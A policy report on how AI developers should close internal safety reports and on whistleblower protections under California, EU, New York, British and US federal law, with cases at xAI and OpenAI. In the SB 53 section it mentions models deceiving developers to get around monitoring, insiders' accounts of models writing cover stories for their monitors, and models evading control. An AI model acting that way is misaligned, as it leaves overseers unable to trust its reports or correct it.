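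Institutions don't reliably record their evidence and reasons for ending a review, even when the law requires it. The Office of Research Integrity studied inquiry reports that institutions had not submitted to it and found more than half significantly deficient. A third addressed no more than four of the nine criteria for deciding whether an investigation was necessary, and another 28 per cent addressed only five. The decisions may have been correct, but nobody could tell from the reports. An AI developer could prevent some of these omissions with a form that requires the assessor to enter evidence and reasons before closing a claim.

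If a claim would mean severe harm if true, the assessor should close it only after a second reviewer agrees. Suppose an assessor wrongly closes 1 in 10 true claims of this kind. A second reviewer with the same error rate would reduce that to 1 in 100 if their mistakes were independent, but only to about 1 in 20 if the reviewer accepted half of the assessor's mistakes. The second reviewer should therefore read the evidence before reading the assessor's conclusion. A second review of the vague hotline message might take five minutes.

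The reporter should get a written answer that addresses each claim and explains what the assessor checked, what the company has changed and how to appeal. The answer can leave out disciplinary measures and details that would help an attacker, but it should be specific enough for the reporter to notice a mistake, so "we have looked into this" is not enough. For example, if the engineer learns that the assessor examined the run of 5 March, they can reply that the safety report relied on a different one.

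AIWI found no appeal procedure in OpenAI's policy, but one could be fairly simple. The reporter would have 30 days to explain what was wrong with the closure, such as overlooked evidence, a question the assessor didn't answer or a conflict of interest. Someone who took no part in the decision and doesn't work for the person who made it would then reply in writing. For severe claims, that should be a member of the board's safety committee with independent technical advice. An anonymous reporter could appeal through the hotline. One appeal for each closure is enough unless new facts emerge, since a determined reporter could otherwise keep a settled matter open indefinitely.

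An AI developer should keep its closure notes for at least the seven years required of research institutions, and longer if it still uses the model or the test. Staff who handle later reports need to be able to search the notes by model and test, but most don't need the reporter's name.

The closure note should also specify what would reopen the review. Sensible triggers include a second independent report, the discovery of a missing log, an incident like the one the reporter warned about, and the failure of a correction. A missed deadline can also be a trigger, so if the new owner of a referred report hasn't replied by the agreed day, the original assessor should take it back.

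The same principle could apply to reports that nobody has decided on. American regulators proposed that an allegation of research misconduct should move automatically to an inquiry if the institution hadn't finished screening it within 30 days, though Report on Research Compliance lists this among the changes they dropped. It would be a good rule for AI developers, at least for severe claims, because a company couldn't avoid an inquiry by delaying the screening.

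### The engineer's report after the rerun

The assessor in the evaluation example has obtained a copy of the log that the engineer couldn't edit. It shows short instructions, no worked examples and one attempt at each question. The testers confirm that they did no stronger run, and the people who approved the release say they relied on the safety report. This evidence substantiates the engineer's claim, regardless of what happens next.

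The company then spends $40,000 to rerun the test with the prompting that the safety report describes. Before the rerun, the assessor estimated a 1 per cent chance that the weak test had missed a dangerous ability. Suppose the stronger test detects such an ability 80 per cent of the time and wrongly flags 1 harmless model in 100. These figures are invented, like the others in the example.

**The rerun finds nothing dangerous.** The chance that the model has the ability falls to about 0.2 per cent. The company corrects the safety report, discloses that the original test was weaker than it had claimed, and publishes the new result. It also checks the logs of the other tests against their descriptions in the safety report, since the same people may have made the same mistake elsewhere. The assessor can then close the employee's report as substantiated and corrected.

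Recording "no issue found" would be wrong, though managers may prefer it because the model turned out to be safe as far as anyone can tell. The engineer never claimed that the model was dangerous, and everything they did claim was true. A false entry would also make the company's statistics less accurate and could count against the engineer the next time they report something.

With the loss figures used earlier, a 0.2 per cent chance of missing a weapons risk could still justify another $40,000 test. That test would need a different design, because a third run of this one might miss the same thing again. The head of testing can take on the decision, with a deadline, so the engineer's report doesn't have to stay open. Whoever closes the review should record in the closure note that a dangerous result in the new test will reopen it.

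If the rerun finds a dangerous ability, the chance that the ability is real rises only to about 45 per cent, because dangerous models are rare enough in this example that false alarms are slightly more common than true ones. Withdrawing the model for a month breaks even at 17 per cent, so the chance is well above that threshold. But a second run takes only about a week, so the company could block detailed answers about biology immediately and decide on a full withdrawal when it has the second result. If it can't block them reliably, it should withdraw the model at once. The assessor informs the board the same day.

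If an independent second run is also positive, the chance that the model has the ability rises to about 98 per cent and the company withdraws the model. If the second run is negative, the chance is still about 14 per cent. The two results don't cancel out, because the test misses a real ability more often than it detects one that isn't there. The model should keep its restrictions until somebody can explain why the results differ.

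After two positive results, the company needs to add safeguards and have people who didn't build the safeguards try to get around them. It should search its usage records for anyone who may already have obtained dangerous help. The launch committee's original approval relied on a false account of the tests, so it also has to decide again, with an accurate account, whether to offer the model. The assessor can close the engineer's report when the safeguards have passed that check and the company has corrected the safety report. If the committee wants to put the model back on sale before then, the engineer's report stays open and the board decides whether to resume sales.

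## Which reports about AI risk the law protects

*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing in order to keep releases on schedule. Most whistleblower laws protect people who report that someone has broken the law. Weak oversight may be dangerous, but it isn't in itself illegal, so an employee who warns about it may have no legal protection if the company punishes them.

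Legislators can close this gap by protecting warnings about dangers even when no one has broken a law. They can also make the dangerous conduct illegal, so that ordinary whistleblower law covers reports about it. California has done some of both, while the European Union has mostly made the conduct illegal.

### California

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees in every industry who report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law. They can report it to a government or law enforcement agency, a manager above them, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the violation. LawAI points out that the section does not protect contractors, or employees who warn of a danger that breaks no law.

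SB 53 makes section 1102.5 more useful because it gives AI developers new duties, and employees can report a breach of them. A large frontier developer (one whose group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year) must comply with its own published safety framework. Before SB 53, a developer could ignore its own safety policy without breaking any law. Now any of its employees can report it to the state's Attorney General for doing so. Employees have more to report when a developer makes specific promises in its framework, which gives developers a reason to promise less.

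Frontier developers of any size must also tell California's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Most such incidents involve actual harm. The exception is when a model deceives the developer to get around monitoring, which must be reported if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke deception. Some insiders who spoke to Axios described models that wrote cover stories for the people monitoring them. If one of those episodes met this definition and the company didn't report it, an employee could report that failure as a violation. LawAI notes that this gives developers a reason to tell staff which incidents they have reported.

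Besides creating these duties, SB 53 protects some warnings about dangers that break no law. The danger must be specific and substantial, and it must result from a catastrophic risk, which the California Legislature defines narrowly. More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, must be foreseeable from a single incident in which a model does one of the following:

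- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

This protection applies only to a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI thinks most employees whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered. A broad reading would also cover everyone in information security, because stolen model weights can cause a critical safety incident. A narrow reading would cover only the part of the safety team that works on catastrophic risk. The engineer in the evaluation example maintains the software for a biological-weapons test, and a court could decide that this counts as assessing the risk or that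 only the testers assess it.

A covered employee can take a warning to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager above them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. They don't have to raise it within the company first. But LawAI doubts that a warning to the government would achieve much, because the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act when nobody has broken the law, and because no federal agency has established jurisdiction over such risks.

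Employees may also be unsure whether their employer is a frontier developer, because that depends on how much computing power the company used to train its models, which it may not disclose. In January 2026, LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. That count is probably out of date, because developers have trained many new models since then.

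### Three reports under California law

Suppose a large developer's safety framework states that outside experts check every biological-weapons test. An accountant notices that the company stopped paying those experts a year ago. The company has apparently broken its framework and made a false statement about it, so Section 1102.5 protects the accountant for reporting this to the Attorney General or a manager, even though the accountant isn't a covered employee.

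The accountant would still be protected even if the company showed that the statement was honest and reasonable, because section 1102.5 requires only reasonable cause to believe there was a violation. The engineer in the evaluation example likewise does not need to be a covered employee to be protected for reporting the inaccurate description of the test.

In another case, a safety researcher at the same company believes that a model acting on its own could attack a hospital's computers and cause about 40 deaths. The researcher is a covered employee and the attack is of a listed kind, but 40 deaths is below the threshold. LawAI criticizes the threshold with a similar example, a risk of 49 deaths, and points out that New York protects warnings of significant harm to even one person.

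Because the threshold counts deaths and serious injuries together, it is slightly less strict than these numbers suggest. An attack that killed 40 people and seriously injured 11 would meet it, so the researcher should estimate injuries as well. They should also check whether the company has violated its framework, since any employee can report that, however few lives are at stake.

Even so, the threshold gives odd results. A 1 per cent chance of an attack that kills 3,000 people, an average loss of 30 lives, may well count as a catastrophic risk, while a near-certain loss of 40 lives doesn't. A model that kills 40 people in each of ten incidents doesn't count either, because the threshold applies to each incident separately. A cyberattack on the hospital isn't covered if a human criminal directs the model to carry it out, however many victims there are.

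In the last case, the company hires a contractor to test a model's safeguards, and the contractor finds that the model gives expert help with a pathogen that could kill thousands. The danger clearly qualifies, but SB 53 and the Labor Code protect only employees. A contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract could argue in court that they are an employee. Unless that argument succeeds, the developer could end the contract because of the warning without violating SB 53. This is a serious omission, since developers often use outside people for this work. OpenAI's policy does cover contractors, but a company policy protects them less than a statute would.

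SB 53 leaves many reports about AI risk unprotected. For example, before the Tumbler Ridge attack, OpenAI debated internally whether to alert the police to a user. The danger came from a human, the number of victims was far below SB 53's threshold, and no rule clearly required OpenAI to alert the police. An employee who had done so against the company's wishes would probably have had no protection under either California law.

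### The European Union

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies the Whistleblowing Directive to reports of breaches of the Act, and has done so since 2 August 2026. The directive covers far more people than California law does. It protects employees, self-employed contractors, the staff of subcontractors and suppliers, former workers and job applicants. It also protects colleagues and relatives who could suffer retaliation because of their connection to the person who reports. LawAI thinks California's SB 53 could discourage people in the San Francisco Bay Area from reporting because it doesn't protect family members, and both partners in a couple there often work in AI.

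The directive covers breaches of EU law, so it doesn't protect every warning of danger. However, it defines a breach to include conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule, and it protects reports of reasonable suspicions about breaches that are very likely to happen. The AI Act also gives developers broad duties. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Many dangerous decisions will therefore at least arguably breach EU law.

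The AI Act sets no minimum number of deaths, so the researcher who fears 40 deaths could report that the company had failed to assess or reduce a risk to public safety. The contractor could do the same. But if the company had assessed the risk properly and taken the measures the Act requires, a report that simply disagreed with its judgment would have no clear protection.

The EU whistleblower directive lets a reporter go directly to an authority without telling the company first. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened an online channel for reports about the AI Act in November 2025. The channel accepts anonymous reports, and the Office can reply through a secure inbox. An engineer employed in San Francisco could also use it, but the directive takes effect through the national laws of EU member states, so it may not protect them if they lose their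 job.

### Other states and Britain

New York's general whistleblower law already covers much of what SB 53 omits. It protects employees, former employees and many independent contractors who reasonably believe that their employer's conduct poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They don't need to identify a violation or estimate how many people would die. They can report the danger to a supervisor or a public body, but they must usually make a good-faith effort to notify the employer before going to a public body.

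New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier models that takes effect in January 2027, passed without a whistleblower section like SB 53's. But it gives employees more to report, because a developer that breaches the Act's new safety duties will be violating state law. Illinois's frontier law, SB 315, should have a similar effect once its duties apply. Since 2025, the older Illinois Whistleblower Act has also protected employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

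A Utah bill on frontier AI would have given whistleblowers a right to sue. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the Senate after the White House wrote to oppose it.

Under British law, a protected disclosure can be about a danger to anyone's health or safety, as well as about a crime or a breach of a legal duty. The danger can be in another country, and it doesn't have to involve a crime or threaten a minimum number of people. The law defines workers broadly enough to include agency staff, but not every self-employed contractor. The main difficulty is finding somebody outside the company to tell. The law makes it easier to report to certain regulators about the subjects they cover, but Britain has no regulator dedicated to AI. A worker can report leaked personal data to the data-protection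 regulator, but there is no obvious regulator to tell about a model that evades control.

### Existing federal law in the United States

No federal statute specifically protects private employees who report AI risk, but they may be protected if the same facts reveal another kind of wrongdoing. Staff of listed companies, such as Google's parent and Meta, can report suspected securities fraud. The Securities and Exchange Commission has charged two investment advisers with misrepresenting their use of AI (Legal 500, *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders*, 2026). The False Claims Act covers people who report that a developer has cheated the government, for example by making false claims about testing when selling it a model. These laws suit the engineer's report about a misdescribed test, which could mislead investors, better than the researcher's fear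 of 40 deaths, because taking a risk isn't fraud in itself.

Federal contracting law may protect more reports. It covers employees of federal contractors and subcontractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and a parallel provision covers defence contractors. They can report to Congress, an inspector general or certain other officials, or to someone at the company responsible for investigating. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI have had contracts with the Defense Department. Read literally, the law doesn't require the danger to come from the contract, but a company would probably argue that a consumer chatbot has nothing to do with its military work. An employee should get legal advice before relying on this law.

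### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, introduced the federal *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025 with senators from both parties. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal law related to AI, a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. They must reasonably believe what they report, but the bill sets no minimum number of deaths for a danger to qualify.

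Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, emphasises that whistleblowers would not have to prove that anyone had broken the law. The Act would protect reports to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, any member of Congress, a supervisor or a colleague with authority to act. An employee could therefore warn the company first without losing federal protection.

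But Congress should close a gap in the bill's wording. The bill protects reports about a failure to respond to a danger, and the company may not have had a chance to respond when an employee first warns it. A company could argue that the bill doesn't protect the employee until the second warning. Covering information about the danger itself would close this gap.

The following table applies each law to three reports: the accountant's report of a false statement about outside checks, a warning of 40 deaths where nobody has broken a rule, and the contractor's warning about a pathogen. We assume that each reporter has a reasonable belief and chooses a permitted recipient.

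| Law | False statement about safety | Risk of 40 deaths | Contractor's warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 | Yes | No | No |
| California, SB 53's rule for covered employees | Not for an accountant | Only if injuries or damage bring it over the threshold | No |
| New York's general law | Yes, if it breaks a law | Yes | Probably |
| EU directive | Yes, if it suggests a breach of the AI Act | Only if it suggests a breach of the AI Act | Yes, on the same condition |
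| UK | Yes, if it breaks a legal duty or hides a danger | Yes | Depends on the working arrangement |
| US law on federal contractors | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not in force) | Yes, if it breaks federal law or shows an unaddressed danger | Yes, if the company failed to respond | Yes, on the same condition |

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act has not become law. It went to the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, and 22 organisations wrote to the committee's chairman in support, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any one senator can stop by objecting. The attempt failed, and Legal 500 described the bill as still pending on 5 November.

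The bill has little time left. It will lapse if it hasn't passed when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*), and somebody would then have to introduce it again. Democrats will control both chambers, and three of the five senators who introduced it with Grassley are Democrats, so the change of majority needn't hurt its chances.

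### Whether federal law would override the states

Congress is also considering whether to preempt, or override, state AI laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told federal agencies to identify and challenge state AI rules they considered onerous. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida replied that an executive order can't block the states (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). SB 53 stays in force unless a court or Congress decides otherwise.

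A House discussion draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden for three years state laws on how companies build AI models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the draft would have left general privacy, consumer-protection and civil-rights laws alone. The office of Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the draft, said federal rules would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

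The draft was later split into several bills, and the relevant one is now the FRONTIER Act. Broadband Breakfast describes its preemption clause as barring states from imposing obligations on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. If that description is accurate, the clause would not directly override a state ban on punishing employees, because such a ban regulates employment. It is less clear that SB 53's requirement to run an anonymous channel would survive, because a developer could argue that the channel is part of the state's system for reporting risk.

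Preemption could still weaken the state protections indirectly. If Congress voided California's duty to follow a safety framework, the accountant would no longer be reporting a violation of California law. They would still be protected if the FRONTIER Act imposed the same duty, because section 1102.5 also covers violations of federal law. Without an equivalent federal duty, the accountant could lose protection even though no whistleblower provision had changed.

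The latest proposal would override fewer state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws less strict than the federal one. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes. Whatever version advances, its drafters could avoid years of litigation by adding a sentence that preserves state whistleblower laws.

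### Confidentiality agreements and trade secrets

Grassley's office says that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage AI employees from talking to the federal government. SB 53 partly deals with this in California by barring frontier developers from making or enforcing contracts that stop covered employees from giving protected warnings to the people the law lists. Developers also may not enter into contracts that stop covered employees from reporting violations under section 1102.5.

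If these rules had existed in 2024, OpenAI's exit agreement could not have stopped a covered employee from going to the Attorney General. But Daniel Kokotajlo wanted to be able to criticise the company in public, which the rules don't cover. SB 53 doesn't mention former employees, so it is unclear how far it protects someone who left before making a disclosure. The federal bill explicitly covers former staff, and no contract or arbitration agreement could waive the rights it creates.

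A federal rule forbids impeding anyone from telling the Securities and Exchange Commission about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement. British law voids an agreement to the extent that it prevents a protected disclosure, and the EU directive forbids waivers of its protections.

Trade secrets are a harder case because a useful report about a model often contains them. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to a person who confidentially reveals a trade secret to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The engineer could therefore send the test log to the Attorney General as evidence of a false statement. A covered employee who warns of a danger that breaks no law has less protection. SB 53 forbids the developer from retaliating for the warning or enforcing a contract that blocks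 it, but gives no express immunity from a trade-secret claim. Such an employee should leave out technical details that the official doesn't need and ask a lawyer about the rest.

### Going public

SB 53, section 1102.5 and the federal bill list officials and people inside the company as recipients of protected reports, but not journalists. LawAI notes that SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect public disclosure even when danger is imminent. In California, an employee who tells the Attorney General about a lethal flaw and gets no response therefore has no clearly protected next step.

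The EU directive allows people to go public if they have reported to an authority, with or without telling the company first, and the authority has not taken appropriate action in time, usually within three months. They can go public without reporting first if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may present an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as irreversible damage. They can also do so if reporting to an authority would expose them to retaliation or be unlikely to succeed, for instance because someone may destroy the evidence.

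Suppose a developer plans to publish a model's weights on Friday, and an employee has good evidence that the company never did the risk assessment the AI Act requires. Nobody can recall published weights, so the employee would have a strong argument for telling a journalist on Wednesday without going to the AI Office first. That argument is much weaker if the company instead sells access to the model on its own servers and can withdraw it at any time. In either case, the employee should reveal no more than is necessary to show the breach.

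British law also protects some disclosures to the press, but under stricter conditions than for a report to the employer. The worker must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and must not act for personal gain, and going to the press must be reasonable in the circumstances. The worker must usually also have reported the matter already or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up. The rules are looser for an exceptionally serious failure.

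The EU's approach is fairly close to what the signatories of the 2024 open letter wanted from companies, and it gives companies and authorities time to act first. California should adopt something similar.

### How broad the protection should be

The National Whistleblower Center, which supports the federal bill, compares AI employees with people who report safety problems in nuclear power and aviation. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to expand the current proposals and argue that good whistleblower laws suit the industry they cover. A law that protected reports about a new danger only after legislators had banned it would protect employees too late.

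There are also reasons to keep protection narrow. LawAI acknowledges that limiting SB 53's catastrophic-risk rule to people who work on those risks makes it more likely that the Attorney General will hear from someone who understands them. The federal bill is much broader. It isn't limited to frontier developers, so it could cover both OpenAI and a hospital that uses AI to read scans. Congress would have to decide whether the law should cover only AI companies or most employers that make serious use of AI.

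None of these laws requires a company to follow the advice of an employee who reports a danger. The danger must also be specific and substantial, so a general complaint about the pace of development wouldn't be protected. Transformer reported that executives worry about leaked trade secrets and about companies becoming unmanageable. The second worry is overstated if it means that every worried employee could stop a launch. Managers would have to justify later decisions about a reporting employee's job more carefully, which is a real burden, but a company that can explain its personnel decisions should be able to bear it.

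The worry about trade secrets is more serious. California exempts covered employees' reports from its public-records law, and its officials must strongly consider trade secrets and security before passing a report on. The federal bill would let an employee go to any member of Congress and has no equivalent safeguards. A report could contain details of a model's defences or how to make a pathogen, and leaking those details would be dangerous. Congress could deal with this by providing a secure route for such reports and requiring officials to keep them confidential. That would be better than narrowing the subjects employees may report, because the most sensitive reports are often about the worst dangers.

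## Retaliation, and discipline on other grounds

Suppose the testers in the evaluation example did repeat the biological-weapons test with strong prompting, on a system the engineer couldn't see. The assessor correctly closes the engineer's report as not substantiated, and a month later the company fires the engineer. The firing may still be illegal, because the engineer had good grounds for the mistaken belief. A firing could also be lawful even if the report was true, provided the company fired the engineer for harassing a colleague and would have done so without the report.

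A company therefore needs separate reasons and evidence for the two decisions. Test logs can show whether the engineer was right about the prompting. Whether the firing was retaliation depends on who made the decision, what they knew and how the company treats other employees who behave the same way.

### Obvious and subtle punishment

An adverse action is something an employer does that makes an employee's job materially worse. CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit Within California’s TFAIA*, a guide to SB 53 for lawyers, lists firing, demotion, cuts in pay or hours, harassment and reassignment to undesirable roles.

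Managers at an AI developer can also punish someone without changing their title or salary. In the evaluation example, they might:

- halve the computing power for the engineer's experiments, which leaves little to show at the next performance review;
- remove the engineer's access to test logs and call this a security measure;
- stop inviting the engineer to launch meetings;
- give the engineer less stock than colleagues with the same rating.

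Each of these can have an innocent explanation. The company may be short of computing power, or may have restricted the logs for everyone after a leak. A court is unlikely to count one missed invitation as an adverse action, though it might count months of exclusion. Losing access to the logs deserves particular suspicion because it also prevents the engineer from noticing the next fault.

### Proof under California law

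Since 2003, section 1102.6 of California's Labor Code has divided the burden of proof between employer and employee in cases where the employee reported violations under section 1102.5. SB 53 has the same rule for covered employees who warn of a catastrophic danger.

1. The employee must show by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely than not, that the report was a contributing factor in the adverse action. It doesn't have to be the only reason or the main one.
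2. The employer must then show, with "clear and convincing" evidence, that it had legitimate reasons unconnected with the report and would have done the same thing if the employee had kept quiet.

Clear and convincing evidence is a higher standard than a preponderance, but it has no official percentage. Suppose, for illustration, that it means 75 per cent, and that a jury thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the engineer's report contributed to the firing and a 65 per cent chance that the company would have fired the engineer anyway. The engineer wins because the company needed to reach 75 per cent, even though the jury thinks it would probably have made the same decision.

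Some courts nevertheless kept using an older federal test, under which the employee had to prove that the employer's stated reason was a pretext. The California Supreme Court ended this in a case brought by Wallen Lawson, who looked after PPG's paint in Lowe's hardware stores. Lawson alleged that his supervisor had ordered him to tint slow-selling paint in shades customers hadn't ordered, so that Lowe's would have to sell it at a deep discount and PPG wouldn't have to buy it back. He sent two anonymous complaints to the company's ethics hotline and told the supervisor he wouldn't take part. PPG investigated and eventually told the supervisor to stop, but left him in charge of Lawson's evaluations. Some months later, the supervisor and his boss recommended firing Lawson, and PPG fired him.

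PPG had a plausible reason for firing Lawson. He often missed his sales targets, his evaluation scores had fallen, and PPG had found that he failed to meet the goals of a performance plan. A federal trial court rejected his claim because he couldn't show that this reason was a pretext. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* (2022), Justice Kruger held for a unanimous court that he didn't have to. An employer can be genuinely unhappy with someone's work and also want to punish them for a report, and the employee meets the first burden by showing that the wish to punish contributed to the decision. The court didn't decide whether PPG had retaliated.

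In the evaluation example, suppose the company fires the engineer for missing deadlines three months after the report. If the manager who recommended the firing wrote that the engineer "hasn't been a team player since the testing business", the engineer should meet the first step. The company would then need convincing proof of its own, such as records of missed deadlines from before the report.

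The European Union's Whistleblowing Directive requires the employee to prove less. Once an employee shows that they made a protected report and suffered harm, the court presumes that the harm was retaliation. The employer must then prove that it acted on duly justified grounds.

### How far the employer's motive matters

In *Lawson*, the California court said that liability requires proof of "retaliatory intent". Two years later, the US Supreme Court held that a whistleblower suing under a different law doesn't have to prove retaliatory intent. The Supreme Court used the phrase to mean something like ill will, so the rulings conflict less than they seem to.

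Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for customers of the bank UBS and had to certify that it reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that two leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to slant it. UBS fired him about a month after his second complaint. Murray sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects staff of listed companies who report suspected securities violations. According to Justia's summary of *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), UBS argued that he had no evidence of animus on his supervisor's part. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that he had to prove that his report contributed to the firing, but not that anyone at the bank disliked him for it.

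A manager who likes the engineer might transfer them to a worse job, sincerely thinking the engineer would be happier away from the testers. Under *Murray*, the manager's kindness is no defence if the report was the reason for the transfer.

The employer's reasons still matter in a narrower sense. In a separate opinion quoted by the law firm Ogletree Deakins, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that the employee must show that "a reason for the adverse decision was the employee’s protected conduct". The California court probably meant much the same by retaliatory intent, since Kruger wrote of a retaliatory reason that contributed to the decision and did not separately require spite. But *Murray* interpreted a federal statute, so it doesn't settle what California law requires.

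The Second Circuit overturned the verdict for Murray by two votes to one in *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025). The trial judge had told the jury that a contributing factor was one that "tended to affect in any way" the bank's decision, but the majority held that a report must actually help to cause the firing. It gave the example of a company that asks its lawyers about the risk of a lawsuit before it fires a whistleblower. The report affected how the company carried out the firing, but it may have played no part in the decision to fire.

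The ruling cost Murray an award of $903,300 and another $1.77 million for legal bills, according to Insurance Journal (2025). His lawyers then asked the Supreme Court to rule that a company breaks the law if it lets whistleblowing influence such decisions in any way. Claims Journal's *Supreme Court Declines Bid to Revive UBS Whistleblower’s Jury Award* (2025) reported that the justices refused to hear the appeal. The case therefore went back to the trial court more than 13 years after UBS fired him.

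The looser wording may survive in California. Kruger quoted nearly the same phrase from a federal railway case, but only to illustrate what a contributing factor is. The Second Circuit warned against turning such phrases into jury instructions. An employee who can show only that managers discussed the report before the firing can't count on winning in either court.

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, so Sarbanes-Oxley now matters to more AI staff. An employee who relies on that law must still connect the danger they report to something like fraud.

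### Remedies and penalties

An employee who proves retaliation under section 1102.5 can recover damages, and a court can order the employer to stop. SB 53 extends these remedies to covered employees who warn of a catastrophic danger, and lets courts award attorney's fees to those who win. The fees matter because legal bills can exceed the damages an employee recovers, and Murray's were almost twice his award.

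California's Labor Commissioner can also fine an employer up to $10,000 for each violation. LawAI calls this meagre, given that other violations of SB 53 carry penalties of up to $1 million. A company with revenue of $500 million a year, the threshold for a large frontier developer, takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes. LawAI accepts that the threat of a lawsuit may deter companies more than the fine, but the threat works only if employees are willing to spend years in court.

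Damages also compensate only the person who sues. They don't reflect the harm to the public if employees keep quiet about a dangerous model because they saw the company fire a colleague for reporting a risk. That is a good argument for a fine large enough to affect a developer's decisions. California could start by raising the limit to the $1 million that applies to the rest of SB 53.

### Three disputes at AI companies

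Devin Kim, an early engineer at xAI, sued the company and its parent SpaceX in June 2026. His lawyers' filing, *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, 2026), begins with a claim under section 1102.5. Kim alleges he repeatedly warned that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" unlawful acts, from discrimination to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The Spokesman-Review's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* reports his claim that Elon Musk wanted proper safety testing but that Kim's supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, resisted it. Kim says Ba fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present on safety to company leaders.

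Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?* describes Kim's further allegations that Ba told him "AI will kill us all anyway" and that Ba tried to avoid an audit under European rules by misrepresenting figures about a coding model. Neither company had commented when these articles appeared. Ba left xAI in February 2026, and no court appears to have ruled on the claims.

Kim says the man he had complained about fired him shortly before he could take his concerns higher. If he is right, the timing is useful evidence for the first step of proof. He may have more trouble showing that the law protected his warnings. SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, so he has to rely on section 1102.5, which covers violations of federal, state and local rules. xAI could argue that a warning about future unlawful acts doesn't disclose a violation, and that the section doesn't cover European rules. Kim now heads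 the Center for AI Safety, and he sued three days before SpaceX's planned stock-market listing. He may well have wanted publicity, but that has no bearing on why xAI fired him nine months earlier.

In February 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired Ryan Beiermeister, a vice-president who led its product policy team. She had opposed the company's plan for an "adult mode" that would allow erotic conversations in ChatGPT, partly because she doubted that OpenAI could keep the material away from teenagers. OpenAI accused her of sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she denied. The company said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. Even if her objection contributed to her firing, whistleblower law might not have protected it, because the dispute was about whether the product was a good idea and not clearly about a violation.

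An older case, OpenAI's firing of the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, is less clear-cut because his alleged misconduct was more closely related to his job. Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had written a memo criticising OpenAI's defences against foreign spies, shared it with board members after a serious security incident, and received a warning for doing so. OpenAI later fired him for leaking. By his account, he had removed anything sensitive from a planning document and shared it with three outside researchers for comment. He also said the company told him it was firing him, rather than warning him again, because of the memo. OpenAI told The New York Times that his security concerns had not led to his departure.

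If Aschenbrenner's account of that conversation is accurate, the memo contributed to the firing even if the leak was real. But weak security isn't necessarily illegal, so he might have had no legal claim for reporting it. He doesn't appear to have sued, and no court has tested either side's account.

Outsiders can't tell from these public statements why either company acted. The following evidence would help.

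| Dispute | Company's stated reason | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and xAI | None in the first press reports | Records of any concerns about his work from before September 2025 |
| Beiermeister and OpenAI | Sex discrimination, which she denies | The date of the colleague's complaint, who decided on the firing, and how OpenAI treated similar complaints |
| Aschenbrenner and OpenAI | Leaking, which he disputes | The document he shared, notes of the firing, and how OpenAI treated others who shared such documents |

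### Safeguards against retaliation

After Lawson reported his supervisor, PPG let the supervisor continue evaluating him. Murray's supervisor heard his complaint and later recommended removing him from his job. If Kim's account is accurate, the supervisor he had criticised fired him. The most useful safeguard is therefore to keep anyone with a stake in an employee's report from making decisions about that employee's job.

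The assessor shouldn't take part in decisions about disciplining the reporter. An assessor who has just found a report to be wrong may hold the mistake against the reporter. Reporters will also be less frank with an assessor who can later recommend a punishment. The assessor's file should stay out of the reporter's personnel record.

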